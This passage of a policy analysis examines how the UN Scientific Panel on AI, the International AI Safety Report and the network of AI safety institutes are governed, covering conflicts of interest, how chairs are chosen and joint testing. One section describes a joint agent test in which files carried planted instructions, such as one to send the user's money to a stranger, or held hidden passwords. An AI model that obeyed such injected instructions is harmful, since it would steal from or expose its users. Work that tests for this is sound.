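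Tucker and colleagues consider it unclear whether governments can filter the panel's reports, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, and whether the panel sets its own agenda. On the first point, the resolution contains no step at which governments approve a text. On the second, Bengio told the Assembly that the members had chosen the seven working groups and agreed on the structure of the report. But governments fixed the subject and the publication date, so the panel cannot take an extra year over a difficult question.

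The rules on conflicts of interest are weaker. Members must declare their interests, but the resolution does not specify who should examine the declarations or when a member must stay out of a discussion. It also does not require anyone to publish the declarations, although donors' gifts must be public.

In June the European Union's representative asked how the panel handled conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The EU also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal discussions. Pakistan's representative asked for protection against the influence of large technology companies, and Uganda's asked that commercial or national monopolies not sway the panel.

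In reply, Ressa distinguished interest in the panel, which she called healthy, from interference. She said the panel guards against interference through continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. Members raise any worries about undue influence, and "we're very transparent about it among the panel", she said. These precautions are sensible, but only panel members can see them, so outsiders cannot check them.

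### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of Salesforce, a business software company, and a professor at Stanford.

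The limits of two members per nationality and two per affiliation did not prevent this pattern, because the four are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy and work for different companies. The UN's short biographies show that at least 11 members hold a post at an American company or university, although only two are listed under the United States.

Other members also have commercial ties. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian bank that Ukraine complained about. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that works on AI and quantum computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a Chinese research laboratory. The biographies are only a few lines long and do not mention shares, consulting fees or research grants, which are common sources of conflicts of interest.

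People from industry are worth including because they know how companies build and test AI systems, and a panel without them would depend more on what companies choose to publish. Four members are also too few to control a group of 40. Nobody has produced evidence that any of the four steered the report towards an employer's interests. The report contains much that their employers may dislike, including warnings about the concentration of AI in a few firms and the lack of reliable ways to control autonomous systems.

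The UN's main reply is that members serve in a personal capacity, but this guarantees less independence for a company employee than for a tenured professor, because the company can promote or dismiss its staff. Oweke notes that some of these firms have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research. An employee may also soften a sentence without being told to. The leading AI developers only review drafts of the Safety Report. The UN Panel could similarly ask its four company employees to comment on passages about their employers but not draft them. It may already do this, but it has not published a rule.

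A conflict of interest can also come from a member's research interests. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear why the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity. They name nobody, but Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer forms of AI.

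The complaint seems only half right. The executive summary also covers deepfakes, mental health, job losses and languages that AI handles badly, and most of the seven working groups deal with similar subjects. But the members have not explained how they ranked their topics, so readers cannot check whether a chair put their own research first.

The dispute resurfaced in September 2026 with Ahmed's *Byline Times* article on the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its headline, the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. Searches found no UN statement on the matter, and so no official account of whose interests were involved or what the panel did about them. Acknowledging a conflict is also different from admitting a breach of the rules, because the resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but does not prohibit them.

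### Five remedies and what they would take

Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden stress that they have found no evidence of capture. They argue that the panel should earn trust by showing how it works, as climate scientists had to. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses. They propose five remedies, three for the panel and two for member states and the UN Secretariat.

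The panel should first publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements. Part of this method already exists. Bengio told the Assembly that each member could read the finished text and approve or reject it. A member who rejected it could not block publication, but the report would record the disagreement at the end. No member used this option. The preliminary report states only that it represents a "broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point. The procedure is sound, and the next report could easily include it.

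The critics also want the text to include competing views and rate the strength of the evidence on a consistent scale. This would help address their criticism that the members rely on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them, even though the members warn that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. A review of existing research has to use what exists, but it could mark which findings rest on a company's own tests so that readers could discount them as they saw fit.

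Another proposal is to publish meeting summaries, the evidence that outsiders submit, and the panel's responses to expert comments. This conflicts with the confidentiality that Ressa described, which allows members from authoritarian countries or large companies to criticise their own governments or employers. Naming speakers in the summaries would remove that protection and might make the panel less independent. Summaries without names, published with the written comments and replies, would be safer and would still show readers which objections the panel rejected.

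As a fourth remedy, Tucker and colleagues want every member's interests declared publicly and in full, the amount and conditions of every donor's gift published, and a standing committee that can exclude a member from a discussion. They compare three existing systems. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

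They prefer the European model because power over AI is so concentrated. The model might put off some candidates, such as scientists who would rather not reveal their investments, but with more than 2,600 applicants for 40 places, the UN can probably fill the panel without them. Publishing the donors' amounts would be even easier, because the secretariat must already know them and no new rule is needed.

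The last remedy is to replace earmarked national donations with a common pool and to separate the scientific work from a secretariat based in ODET, which has its own policy aims. The details of the current donations are secret, so it isn't clear how much of the money is earmarked. A pool would weaken the link between donors and particular pieces of work, but it would not make the funding secure. The IPCC has a pooled fund and still came close to stopping work in 2026. The UN Panel has only four donors, so losing any large one would hurt its budget.

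A complete separation from ODET would require an office with its own posts, and paragraph 10 provides no money for that. A partial separation would cost less and is possible now. The rapporteurs could work on the same terms as the three drafters, answering to the panel on substance and to their own agencies only on administrative matters. The members could also decide which staff see a draft before it is final. Only the General Assembly can go further and give the panel posts in the regular budget. That would end the panel's reliance on borrowed staff, but its funding would then depend on 193 governments negotiating a budget each year and paying their UN dues.

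## How are chairs chosen, and what does rotating them change?

The British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the Safety Report, and the members of the UN Panel elected him as one of their two co-chairs. He can overrule the Safety Report's writers, but at the UN Panel he has to persuade 39 colleagues. Neither body has published a rule on when he should hand over the chair. The Global Dialogue gets new chairs every year. When the Network of AI safety institutes passed its chair from one country to another in 2025, the post was vacant for months.

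| Post | Who fills it | For how long | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report's chair | UK government | No fixed term | Picks the writers and has the final say over the text |
| UN Panel's two co-chairs | The panel's 40 members | No fixed term, but membership ends in February 2029 | Run the meetings and speak for the panel |
| Global Dialogue's two co-chairs | President of the General Assembly | One Dialogue | Choose the main topics and write the summary |
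| Network's chair, 2024–25 | The United States at first; the institutes elected a British successor | Not published | Led the directors' meetings |
| Network's coordinator, since December 2025 | United Kingdom | Not published | Helps to shape joint work on testing methods |

### What a chair can decide

Bengio's power over the Safety Report begins with choosing its writers. The UN Panel's co-chairs could not choose the panel's members, because the General Assembly had already appointed them all.

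If the Safety Report's reviewers can't agree on a passage, Bengio decides. At the UN Panel, members who still object can have their disagreement recorded, but neither co-chair can impose a wording. A chair who works by consensus still has influence, because someone has to decide when to end a discussion, which compromise to try next, and whether to hold another meeting for one objector. Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, had to make many such decisions in the three months before the preliminary report.

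A voting rule would reduce this informal power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an Advisory Council that could amend a report by a two-thirds vote on each change. The council would approve the final text by consensus or, failing that, by the same majority. The paper argued that AI raises a broader range of issues than any traditional panel covers, and that the General Assembly itself decides its most important questions by a two-thirds vote. A fixed threshold makes clear when a dispute is settled, but it also lets a majority vote down an awkward finding. The final resolution contains no such rule.

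The UN Panel's co-chairs have the most power when they present its work. The UN General Assembly provided for the co-chairs, but no other members, to answer governments' questions in its plenary. At the first Global Dialogue, the co-chairs gave the opening presentations, and the programme in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* assigned "brief reflections" to other members. Two of the forty people who negotiated the report therefore decided what governments and journalists would hear first.

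At the press briefing on 1 July 2026, Ressa reduced the report to three headlines: the pace of AI is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. Afterwards, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, each chair often returned to a familiar field. Ressa, a journalist, said the report's "strongest directional claim" was the one in its section on human rights and democracy that governments should regulate the machinery of manipulation rather than police individual pieces of content. That comes close to the policy advice that the panel is not allowed to give. Asked about urgency, Bengio described how AI could speed up AI research until each generation of systems designed a better one, which he called "just one plausible scenario". The executive summary mentions the use of AI to develop AI only in passing. A different pair of chairs could have given the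 same text quite a different emphasis.

Both chairs also campaign on AI outside the panel. At the briefing, Bengio argued for keeping evidence apart from people's preferences, because when they mix "the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. But he also said that he and Ressa were among the scientists active in policy debates outside the UN. Before one remark about citizens putting pressure on governments, Ressa said "this is me speaking not as a panel chair". That distinction is honest, but a minister watching the broadcast may not keep the two roles separate.

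Chairs sometimes have to raise money as well. Bengio has appealed to the General Assembly to pay for more of the UN Panel's meetings. He needs to do this less for the Safety Report, because Britain provides most of its staff.

### The election of March 2026

The UN Panel's members elected Bengio, of Canada, and Ressa, of the Philippines, at their first meeting on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly had appointed the members less than three weeks earlier, and Ressa later described them as people who had never worked together. They had little besides reputation on which to base their choice, and they chose a Turing Award winner and a Nobel laureate. The UN's account of the election doesn't give the number of candidates or votes.

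The resolution requires the members to elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The zero draft also required one from each but let the Secretary-General appoint both, in a clause that the International Chamber of Commerce quoted in its comments (ICC, 2025). The change matters more now that António Guterres is about to leave office, because under the zero draft his successor could have chosen the next chairs.

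Negotiators also loosened the rules on vice-chairs. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the first revision spread two co-chairs and three vice-chairs across the UN's five regional groups, presumably one per group. The second revision asked for "up to three" vice-chairs and only for attention to geographical and gender balance. Negotiators kept this wording.

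The panel can elect up to three vice-chairs but appears to have elected none. In late September 2026 the United Nations listed two co-chairs and 38 other members, but no vice-chairs. The co-chairs are from Canada, which belongs to the UN's group of Western European and other states, and the Philippines, which belongs to the Asia-Pacific group. Africa, Eastern Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean therefore have no officer on the panel. Filling the three vice-chair posts could give each of those regions one.

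The resolution sets no term for the chairs, so Bengio and Ressa could stay until their panel membership ends in February 2029, or the members could replace them next month. It also has no limit on re-election, no procedure for removing a chair, and no provision for a chair's resignation.

### The rules the panel has to write for itself

Governments left these questions, and most others about procedure, to the panel. Oweke writes that its co-chairs and vice-chairs must now both write and administer the rules, although most of the 40 members have little experience of UN politics and procedure. No vice-chairs are in place, so if Oweke is right, the two co-chairs could be deciding how long they themselves serve. The resolution does not assign the job of writing the rules to the chairs, so the whole membership could do it.

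The panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure. At a meeting, the co-chairs told governments about some of its working practices, such as the open working groups and the final chance for each member to reject the text. But these practices are easier to change than published rules, and a new chair would not be bound to keep them.

The European Union handled this better when it set up a scientific panel to help enforce its AI law. *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires members to adopt rules by simple majority, include a voting procedure in them, and review them at least every two years. The rules also need the secretariat's agreement, but the UN Panel should leave that condition out because governments wanted to keep UN staff away from the Panel's decisions.

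The most important missing rule is a definition of consensus. The members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI call their preliminary report a "broad consensus" and affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement, and that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree on some points. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus. Without a published threshold, whoever chairs the meeting largely decides when the group has agreed, a power that the resolution doesn't mention.

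### Bengio at the head of both reports

By March 2026, Bengio had led an interim report and two full editions of the Safety Report. Ressa told reporters that the UN Panel wrote its report in about a month and a half. Bengio's experience of producing reports with a large group of busy scientists probably helped, but the panel also had a fixed deadline, paid drafters and a second chair.

A shared chair can also stop the two bodies from covering the same ground, though two chairs who talked regularly could do the same. The best evidence for a shared chair is that Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 Safety Report partly to complement the UN Panel. But the team published that edition a month before the panel elected him, so he could avoid an overlap without holding both jobs, as long as he had a clear idea of what the panel would do.

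The harder problem is that governments may count one opinion twice. In its preliminary report, the UN Panel warns policymakers of an "evidence dilemma" and cites the Safety Report for it. It also relies on the Safety Report for statements about progress in AI capabilities, the weakness of existing governance tools and the misuse of open models. At the July briefing, Bengio spoke of "what has been called an evidence dilemma" without mentioning that his other report had used the term, and Ressa credited the phrase to "the scientists". The citation is proper, but a minister who hears the same warning from both bodies could easily think they reached it separately.

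Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report's priorities mirror the research of prominent members, and its references allow a rough check. The report cites Bengio's work, but also work by other members, with Bernhard Schölkopf on machine learning, Sonia Livingstone on children's rights, Qinghua Lu on human oversight, and Tuka Alhanai and Anna Korhonen on how AI handles different languages. Experts naturally write about what they know, and this spread makes it less likely that one chair set the agenda. It also supports the critics' broader point that the topics chosen may depend on who happens to be on the panel.

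A famous chair attracts suspicion in any case. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticises the definition of AI in the UN panel's report for leaving out the people and companies that build it. The essay connects this omission to Bengio's public warnings that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. There is no public record of who drafted the definition, and Bengio may have had little to do with it. If the Safety Report had a different chair, critics would at least have to make their case against each report separately.

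Bengio has the final say on the Safety Report but is one of forty members of the UN Panel, so the greater risk is that the Safety Report's framing will pass into the UN's work, as the evidence dilemma did. The UN Panel could reduce this risk by asking Ressa or a vice-chair to oversee any passage that relies heavily on the Safety Report.

Each body is more fragile because Bengio holds both posts. If the Safety Report team publishes a third full edition in early 2027, he will be finishing it while the UN Panel prepares its first comprehensive report for May. Illness, a resignation or a serious loss of trust would leave both bodies without him in the same busy months. The UN Panel would still have Ressa, but the UK government has not announced who would take over the Safety Report.

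### The Network's empty chair

The Network began in November 2024 with Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, as chair. Kelly resigned after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025) reported that the United States remained the chair country but put nobody in the post. The institutes' directors discussed a replacement at the Paris summit in February, where Oliver Ilott, who ran the British institute, offered to serve. They elected him in July for a term starting in November.

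On that timetable, the Network had no chair for about nine months, including four months after it had chosen one. These details come from a single trade press report, which places the Paris summit in May, so the exact sequence is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether Ilott ever took up the post. Within months of being elected, he had left the job that qualified him for it, and by December 2025 the British institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont. That month the UK government announced, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the United Kingdom was becoming "Network Coordinator". The announcement does not mention Ilott or a chair.

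Giving the role to a country solves part of this problem, because the role no longer falls vacant when a director changes. But a country can also lose interest. The United States kept the chair for months without filling it, and a coordinating country could do the same even if nobody resigned. Britain now coordinates the Network and runs most of the Safety Report's secretariat, so both would be affected if the British government lost interest.

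The vacancy did less harm than one might expect. The directors still met, and the British, Korean and Singaporean institutes continued with joint projects, according to Goo. But a decision about the Network's name had to wait. The United States wanted to replace "Safety" with "Standards" and Britain wanted "Security", to match the names of their own institutes, while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted no change. In July the members postponed the question to December, when they settled on a name with none of the three words in it. A chair might have brokered an agreement sooner, though three different preferences among five governments would have been hard for anyone to reconcile.

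Such a gap would do more harm to a scientific report. The institutes can run their tests separately, but the Safety Report's writers need someone to settle disputed passages before publication, and nine months is most of the time between annual reports.

### How to change chairs without losing a year

The President of the General Assembly appoints two chairs for each meeting of the Global Dialogue, one from a developing country and one from a developed country (El Salvador and Estonia in 2026). With this rotation, ten meetings could give twenty countries a turn. A government that dislikes one year's topics also has little reason to fight over them, because different chairs will choose the next ones.

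Rotating the chairs means losing institutional memory. In February, El Salvador's representative promised on behalf of both chairs to seek "coordination and complementarity" with the UN Panel, the United Nations reported. The next pair will have to build that relationship again. They will also have the harder job of negotiating "common understandings" among governments, working partly from a summary they did not write. Officials can preserve some of the knowledge, which may be enough for a two-day meeting. An assessment depends more on judgments that nobody writes down, such as which author needs an early deadline and which reviewer will withdraw an objection after a phone call.

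Rotation is a weaker defence against capture by one country. The Safety Report's chair is a Canadian who works in Montreal, and his dependence on Britain comes from its government's power to appoint him and from the nine staff in its institute. Appointing a new chair every two years would change neither. A less famous successor might find it harder to refuse a request from officials, because the same ministry would have picked them and could decline to reappoint them. Letting the countries on the Expert Advisory Panel approve the next chair would do more to reduce Britain's influence.

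Governments cannot pick the UN Panel's chairs, but rotating them would still keep one person's interests from shaping the report and its presentation year after year, and would give other regions a turn. The IPCC elects new officers for each of its long cycles of reports. The chair of an annual report could oversee two or three editions in much less time than one IPCC cycle, and pass on their experience before leaving.

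The Network's vacancy shows the risk of rotating chairs without a deputy or a set date for the succession. Kelly's departure would have mattered little if a vice-chair had stepped in the next day. Having two co-chairs already gives the UN Panel some of this protection, provided that they do not leave together. Under the present terms, both will leave in February 2029 with the rest of the Panel unless the General Assembly reappoints at least one of them.

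The panel could stagger the change by electing one new co-chair after the May 2027 report and another after the 2028 report. The first would then produce the 2028 report with an experienced partner, but the second would work on a report only if the General Assembly reappointed them in February 2029. One co-chair would still have to come from a developing country and the other from a developed country, but the 38 other members offer plenty of choice. To prepare, the panel could fill the three vice-chair posts now without any government's permission, ideally with people from the regions that have no officer.

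## What part can the network of AI safety institutes play?

The Network would be most useful to a scientific body as a source of test results. It could not easily host one, because it appears to have no budget, staff or legal status. It also has no apparent formal tie to the Safety Report or the UN Panel. Its members depend on their own ministers, and on companies that voluntarily let them test unreleased models. A member can also change quickly. Since 2025, the American institute has had two new names and a new mission, and it has stopped publishing its research.

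### Ten members and a forum

On 21 May 2024, governments at the Seoul summit issued a statement of intent on AI safety science. Six months later, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco and launched the Network. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to research the risks of advanced AI, work on common practices for testing it and shared ways of interpreting the tests, and include countries from every region.

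The network's founders said they would share research and test results "as appropriate" and "in line with our mandates", so no institute has to share anything its government prefers to withhold.

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the Network changed its name in San Diego in December 2025. The change also narrowed its stated purpose. The founders had wanted to help governments understand AI's risks and to suggest ways of reducing them, while the new name covers only measurement, evaluation and science. The narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay, and a scientific panel needs sound measurements more than another body's opinion on policy.

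The British institute listed the same ten members of the Network in February and July 2026. They represent 35 countries if every EU state is counted. Kenya is the only African country among them, and none is in Latin America. India is not a member, although it hosted the February 2026 summit.

China's absence matters most, because Chinese companies build some of the world's leading models. China has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel and scientists on the UN Panel, but no part in the Network's tests or guidance. It is unlikely to join soon. The American institute takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). (NIST, the US standards agency, is the institute's parent body.)

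The founders called the Network a "forum", and neither their mission statement nor the later announcements mention a budget, an office, staff or a legal status. Members presumably pay for their own work. They save effort by meeting alongside large research conferences, as they did in San Diego and Seoul. Britain coordinates the work from its own institute. A forum like this costs little, but it cannot employ staff or hold donors' money.

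### Inside a joint test

The Network's joint tests are its most distinctive work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, a small "proof-of-concept" on one AI model. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) covers the second, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

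| Exercise | Subject | Leaders | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Trial run on one model | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Co-leader |
| February 2025 | Safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Not listed |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | Not listed |

The third exercise tested AI agents, systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) credits 70 contributors from nine of the network's ten members. Britain led the work on cyberattacks, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

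Singapore's part used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained traps. For example, an agent asked to post tweets from a file might find a password in one of them, and had to leave it out or ask the user what to do.

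The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including French and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran two models as agents. The tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to steal money could not move real funds. Two other AI models judged each attempt, and human annotators made their own assessment after seeing the AI judgments. With nine languages and two agents, there could have been 2,844 attempts to check.

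Seah and colleagues calculated two main figures, a pass rate and a discrepancy rate. The pass rate is the share of all tasks that human annotators marked as a pass. The discrepancy rate is the share of tasks on which a human and an AI judge disagreed, excluding tasks the human could not assess. A low discrepancy rate would help small institutes, because AI judges could then do much of the checking.

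A low pass rate can mean that an agent is dangerous, overcautious or not very capable. Agents failed if they refused an innocent request, and they also failed some of the trap tasks if they could not work the tools. A panel that quoted the pass rate without its definition could mislead governments.

The testers mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and treated the scores as secondary. They found few public test sets made for agents, so they had to turn questions written for chatbots into instructions to act. Translating the tasks was fairly simple, but the tools were harder because they were code, and the institutes had to agree on which parts a programmer in each country would actually write in the local language. They had used one AI judge in the previous exercise and added a second so they could compare the two.

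Some choices in the report limit what a scientific body could learn from it. The report calls the models only A, B, C and D, so readers cannot match results to products. The developer of Model B, one of the agents, supported only three of the nine languages, and one of the judges officially supported only English. A poor result in Telugu could therefore come from limited ability in the language as easily as from weak safety training.

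### From joint tests to shared methods

In 2026 the Network has focused on written guidance. In February it published eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting, set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by AISI, the British institute. The members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before building it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, include estimates of uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The members left five questions open, including how much testers should reveal about dangerous capabilities.

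In July 2026, the network's members met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document, which AISI describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for outside evaluators who test AI models. Much of its advice is about comparability and "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The members plan to work on agents next.

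Common reporting practices would address a weakness in scientific assessments. Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same hacking tasks, and one reports a success rate of 20% and the other 60%. The second may have given the model more attempts or better tools. Unless reviewers know these settings, they may report that the evidence is contradictory instead of explaining the difference. Common practices would also help the UN Panel rate the strength of its evidence, as Tucker and colleagues want it to do.

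Three members also published essays on the open questions. France's institute advised testers with little time or money to establish first who will use a result and what finding would change that person's next step. A scientific panel could help by publishing a list of the results it lacks. The UN Panel is only allowed to review existing research, but institutes are free to choose tests that fill the gaps it finds.

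The guidance isn't binding, even on members. It is also somewhat unclear what else the Network does. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, credit it with a database of AI incidents and a training programme for new institutes in developing regions. The Network's announcements of its launch and later meetings mention neither.

### What institutes have that professors lack

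The institutes' main advantages are technical staff and early access to models. The British institute can test some commercial models before release, while university researchers usually have to wait until afterwards. According to Kore and Dhawan, this access goes back to 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained promises from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Getting access a few months earlier can allow an annual report to cover a new model in the current edition instead of the next.

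Few members have resources comparable to the British institute's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one's. Institutes also compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Kore and Dhawan mention joint university appointments, rotating fellowships and sabbaticals from industry as ways to attract staff despite the pay gap, though a tester on leave from an AI company has a conflict of interest.

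Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access does not guarantee useful results. Kore and Dhawan summarise criticisms from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who warn that a developer can inflate a model's score by training it on the test questions. The researchers add that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour, so a test of one version may reveal little about the next.

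The British institute keeps some of its methods secret to stop developers from preparing for its tests. This is sensible, but it prevents outside scientists from checking the work and is hard to reconcile with the Network's own advice that tests should be repeatable. As a compromise, Canada's institute suggests in its essay that testers should state their aims and methods clearly but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

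A scientific panel could work with that rule by citing a finding and describing the method in general terms, leaving out the dangerous part. Readers would still have to trust the institute about whatever it withheld. Another institute could reduce this problem by repeating the test in confidence and publishing only whether it got the same result. The Network is well placed to arrange this because its members already run tests together.

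### When another government controls access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and adds that a British official confirmed it. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. The Americans wanted to make sure their own systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026).

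Britain had little leverage to resist the request, because the companies' cooperation is voluntary. The request was also part of a wider policy. By July the American government was already deciding which companies could use new models from the two developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

The US government appears to have relented within weeks. In October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request and that developers could again share models with Britain before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). The interruption was short, but if it had come just before a report's deadline, the writers would have had no independent results on the newest models. A panel can prepare by arranging to receive evidence from several institutes, though the same request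 from Washington could cut off all the institutes outside the US at once.

### The American institute since 2025

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute helped found the Network and led its first test. By June 2025 the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed it to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards.

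The new mission changed what the institute wanted from the Network. In 2024, it and the other founders promised to work for AI that "benefits all of humanity". Fifteen months later, NIST wrote that the institute took part to promote innovation and "reflect American values", and would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. Other members no doubt pursue their interests too, but few say so as plainly. A scientific body receiving evidence from an institute with this mission would need to know whether the institute had withheld results that did not suit it.

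The United States stayed in the Network, however. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and the Network's July guidance builds on an American document about benchmark tests. So, at least until 2026, the change of government affected the technical work less than it affected the institute's purpose.

That year went much worse for the institute. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired, ABC News reported, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The institute also stopped publishing its research on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. That month the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

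In September Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the heads of the science and cyber offices (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

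Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the staff's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, but more influence inside the government would not help an international panel if the institute's findings remained unpublished.

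The British institute changed less in 2025, but Kore and Dhawan write that it dropped bias from its remit and removed references to "unequal outcomes" from its public materials. The UN Panel covers human rights and social effects, so it would need another source of tests for whether AI systems treat people fairly.

### Four possible links to a scientific body

Neither the Network's mission statement nor the announcements of its San Diego and Seoul meetings mention the Safety Report or the UN Panel. The existing links run through individual institutes and people.

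| Link | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying evidence | Exists through published results | Possible through published results |
| Lending staff | Exists, but only from the British institute | Conceivable |
| Reviewing drafts | Open to institute staff whom a country nominates; no role for the Network | Conceivable |
| Hosting the secretariat in turn | Conceivable | Conceivable |

The institutes could most easily do more by supplying evidence. The Safety Report already draws on the British institute's results, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report, so some of this work reaches the UN indirectly. A short agreement could set a yearly date by which institutes would send both bodies their publishable results, along with their methods and the names of the models tested. The institutes would keep control of anything secret. Both bodies would need to invite testers from China,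 India and other countries outside the Network to contribute on the same terms, to answer the charge that the evidence came from one group of friendly governments.

Lending staff raises harder questions, as the Safety Report's dependence on one British ministry shows. The UN Panel could accept an analyst from an institute as a contribution in kind, since its founding resolution allows voluntary support. But the analyst would still be a government employee, and many developing countries might see the offer as a way for richer ones to influence the text. Having the analyst answer to the panel's members on content, as its three drafters do, would reduce that risk.

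The Network and the UN Panel are already linked through Qinghua Lu, a panel member who is among the 70 contributors to the third joint exercise. This link helps the panel understand the tests, but it depends on one scientist and will end with her term, if not before.

The Network could help review drafts of the Safety Report by checking the facts in the chapters on AI capabilities and safeguards. This would be more useful than a seat on the report's Expert Advisory Panel, to which many of the Network's members already nominate someone. An institute may know from a confidential test that a sentence about the limits of AI is out of date. It could warn the writers to soften the sentence without revealing the test, but the writers should then disclose that they relied on a warning they could not verify.

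Having the institutes take turns as host is the least developed idea. The nearest thing to a proposal is Britain's promise to consider talks among the institutes when it chooses the Safety Report's long-term home. Rotation would spread the cost and end the report's dependence on Britain. But the Network could not employ the secretariat, so each new host would have to draw up contracts and find money under its own law.

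The burden would also be very uneven. If nine staff cost about 1.5% of the British institute's budget, as the earlier rough estimate suggests, they would cost about 12% of the American institute's. A poorer member such as Kenya would probably need outside money, as Malaysia did when it hosted a support unit for the IPCC. If the American institute had hosted the secretariat in 2026, the staff would have worked under three heads in one year, inside an organisation that had stopped publishing. The institutes could avoid most of this by keeping the staff in one place and taking turns only at smaller jobs, such as holding the review meetings.

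## Which arrangement holds up best, and at what cost?

Two separate bodies that share evidence hold up better than any single body, because no donor or government could easily stop both. On rough estimates, the staff of the Safety Report and the UN Panel together cost about $4 million a year, not much more than the IPCC budgets for its secretariat alone. The heavier burden falls on the unpaid experts who write and review for both. Today's arrangement is close to this model, but the two bodies share too much, including their chair, Yoshua Bengio.

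### Three proposals for organising the science

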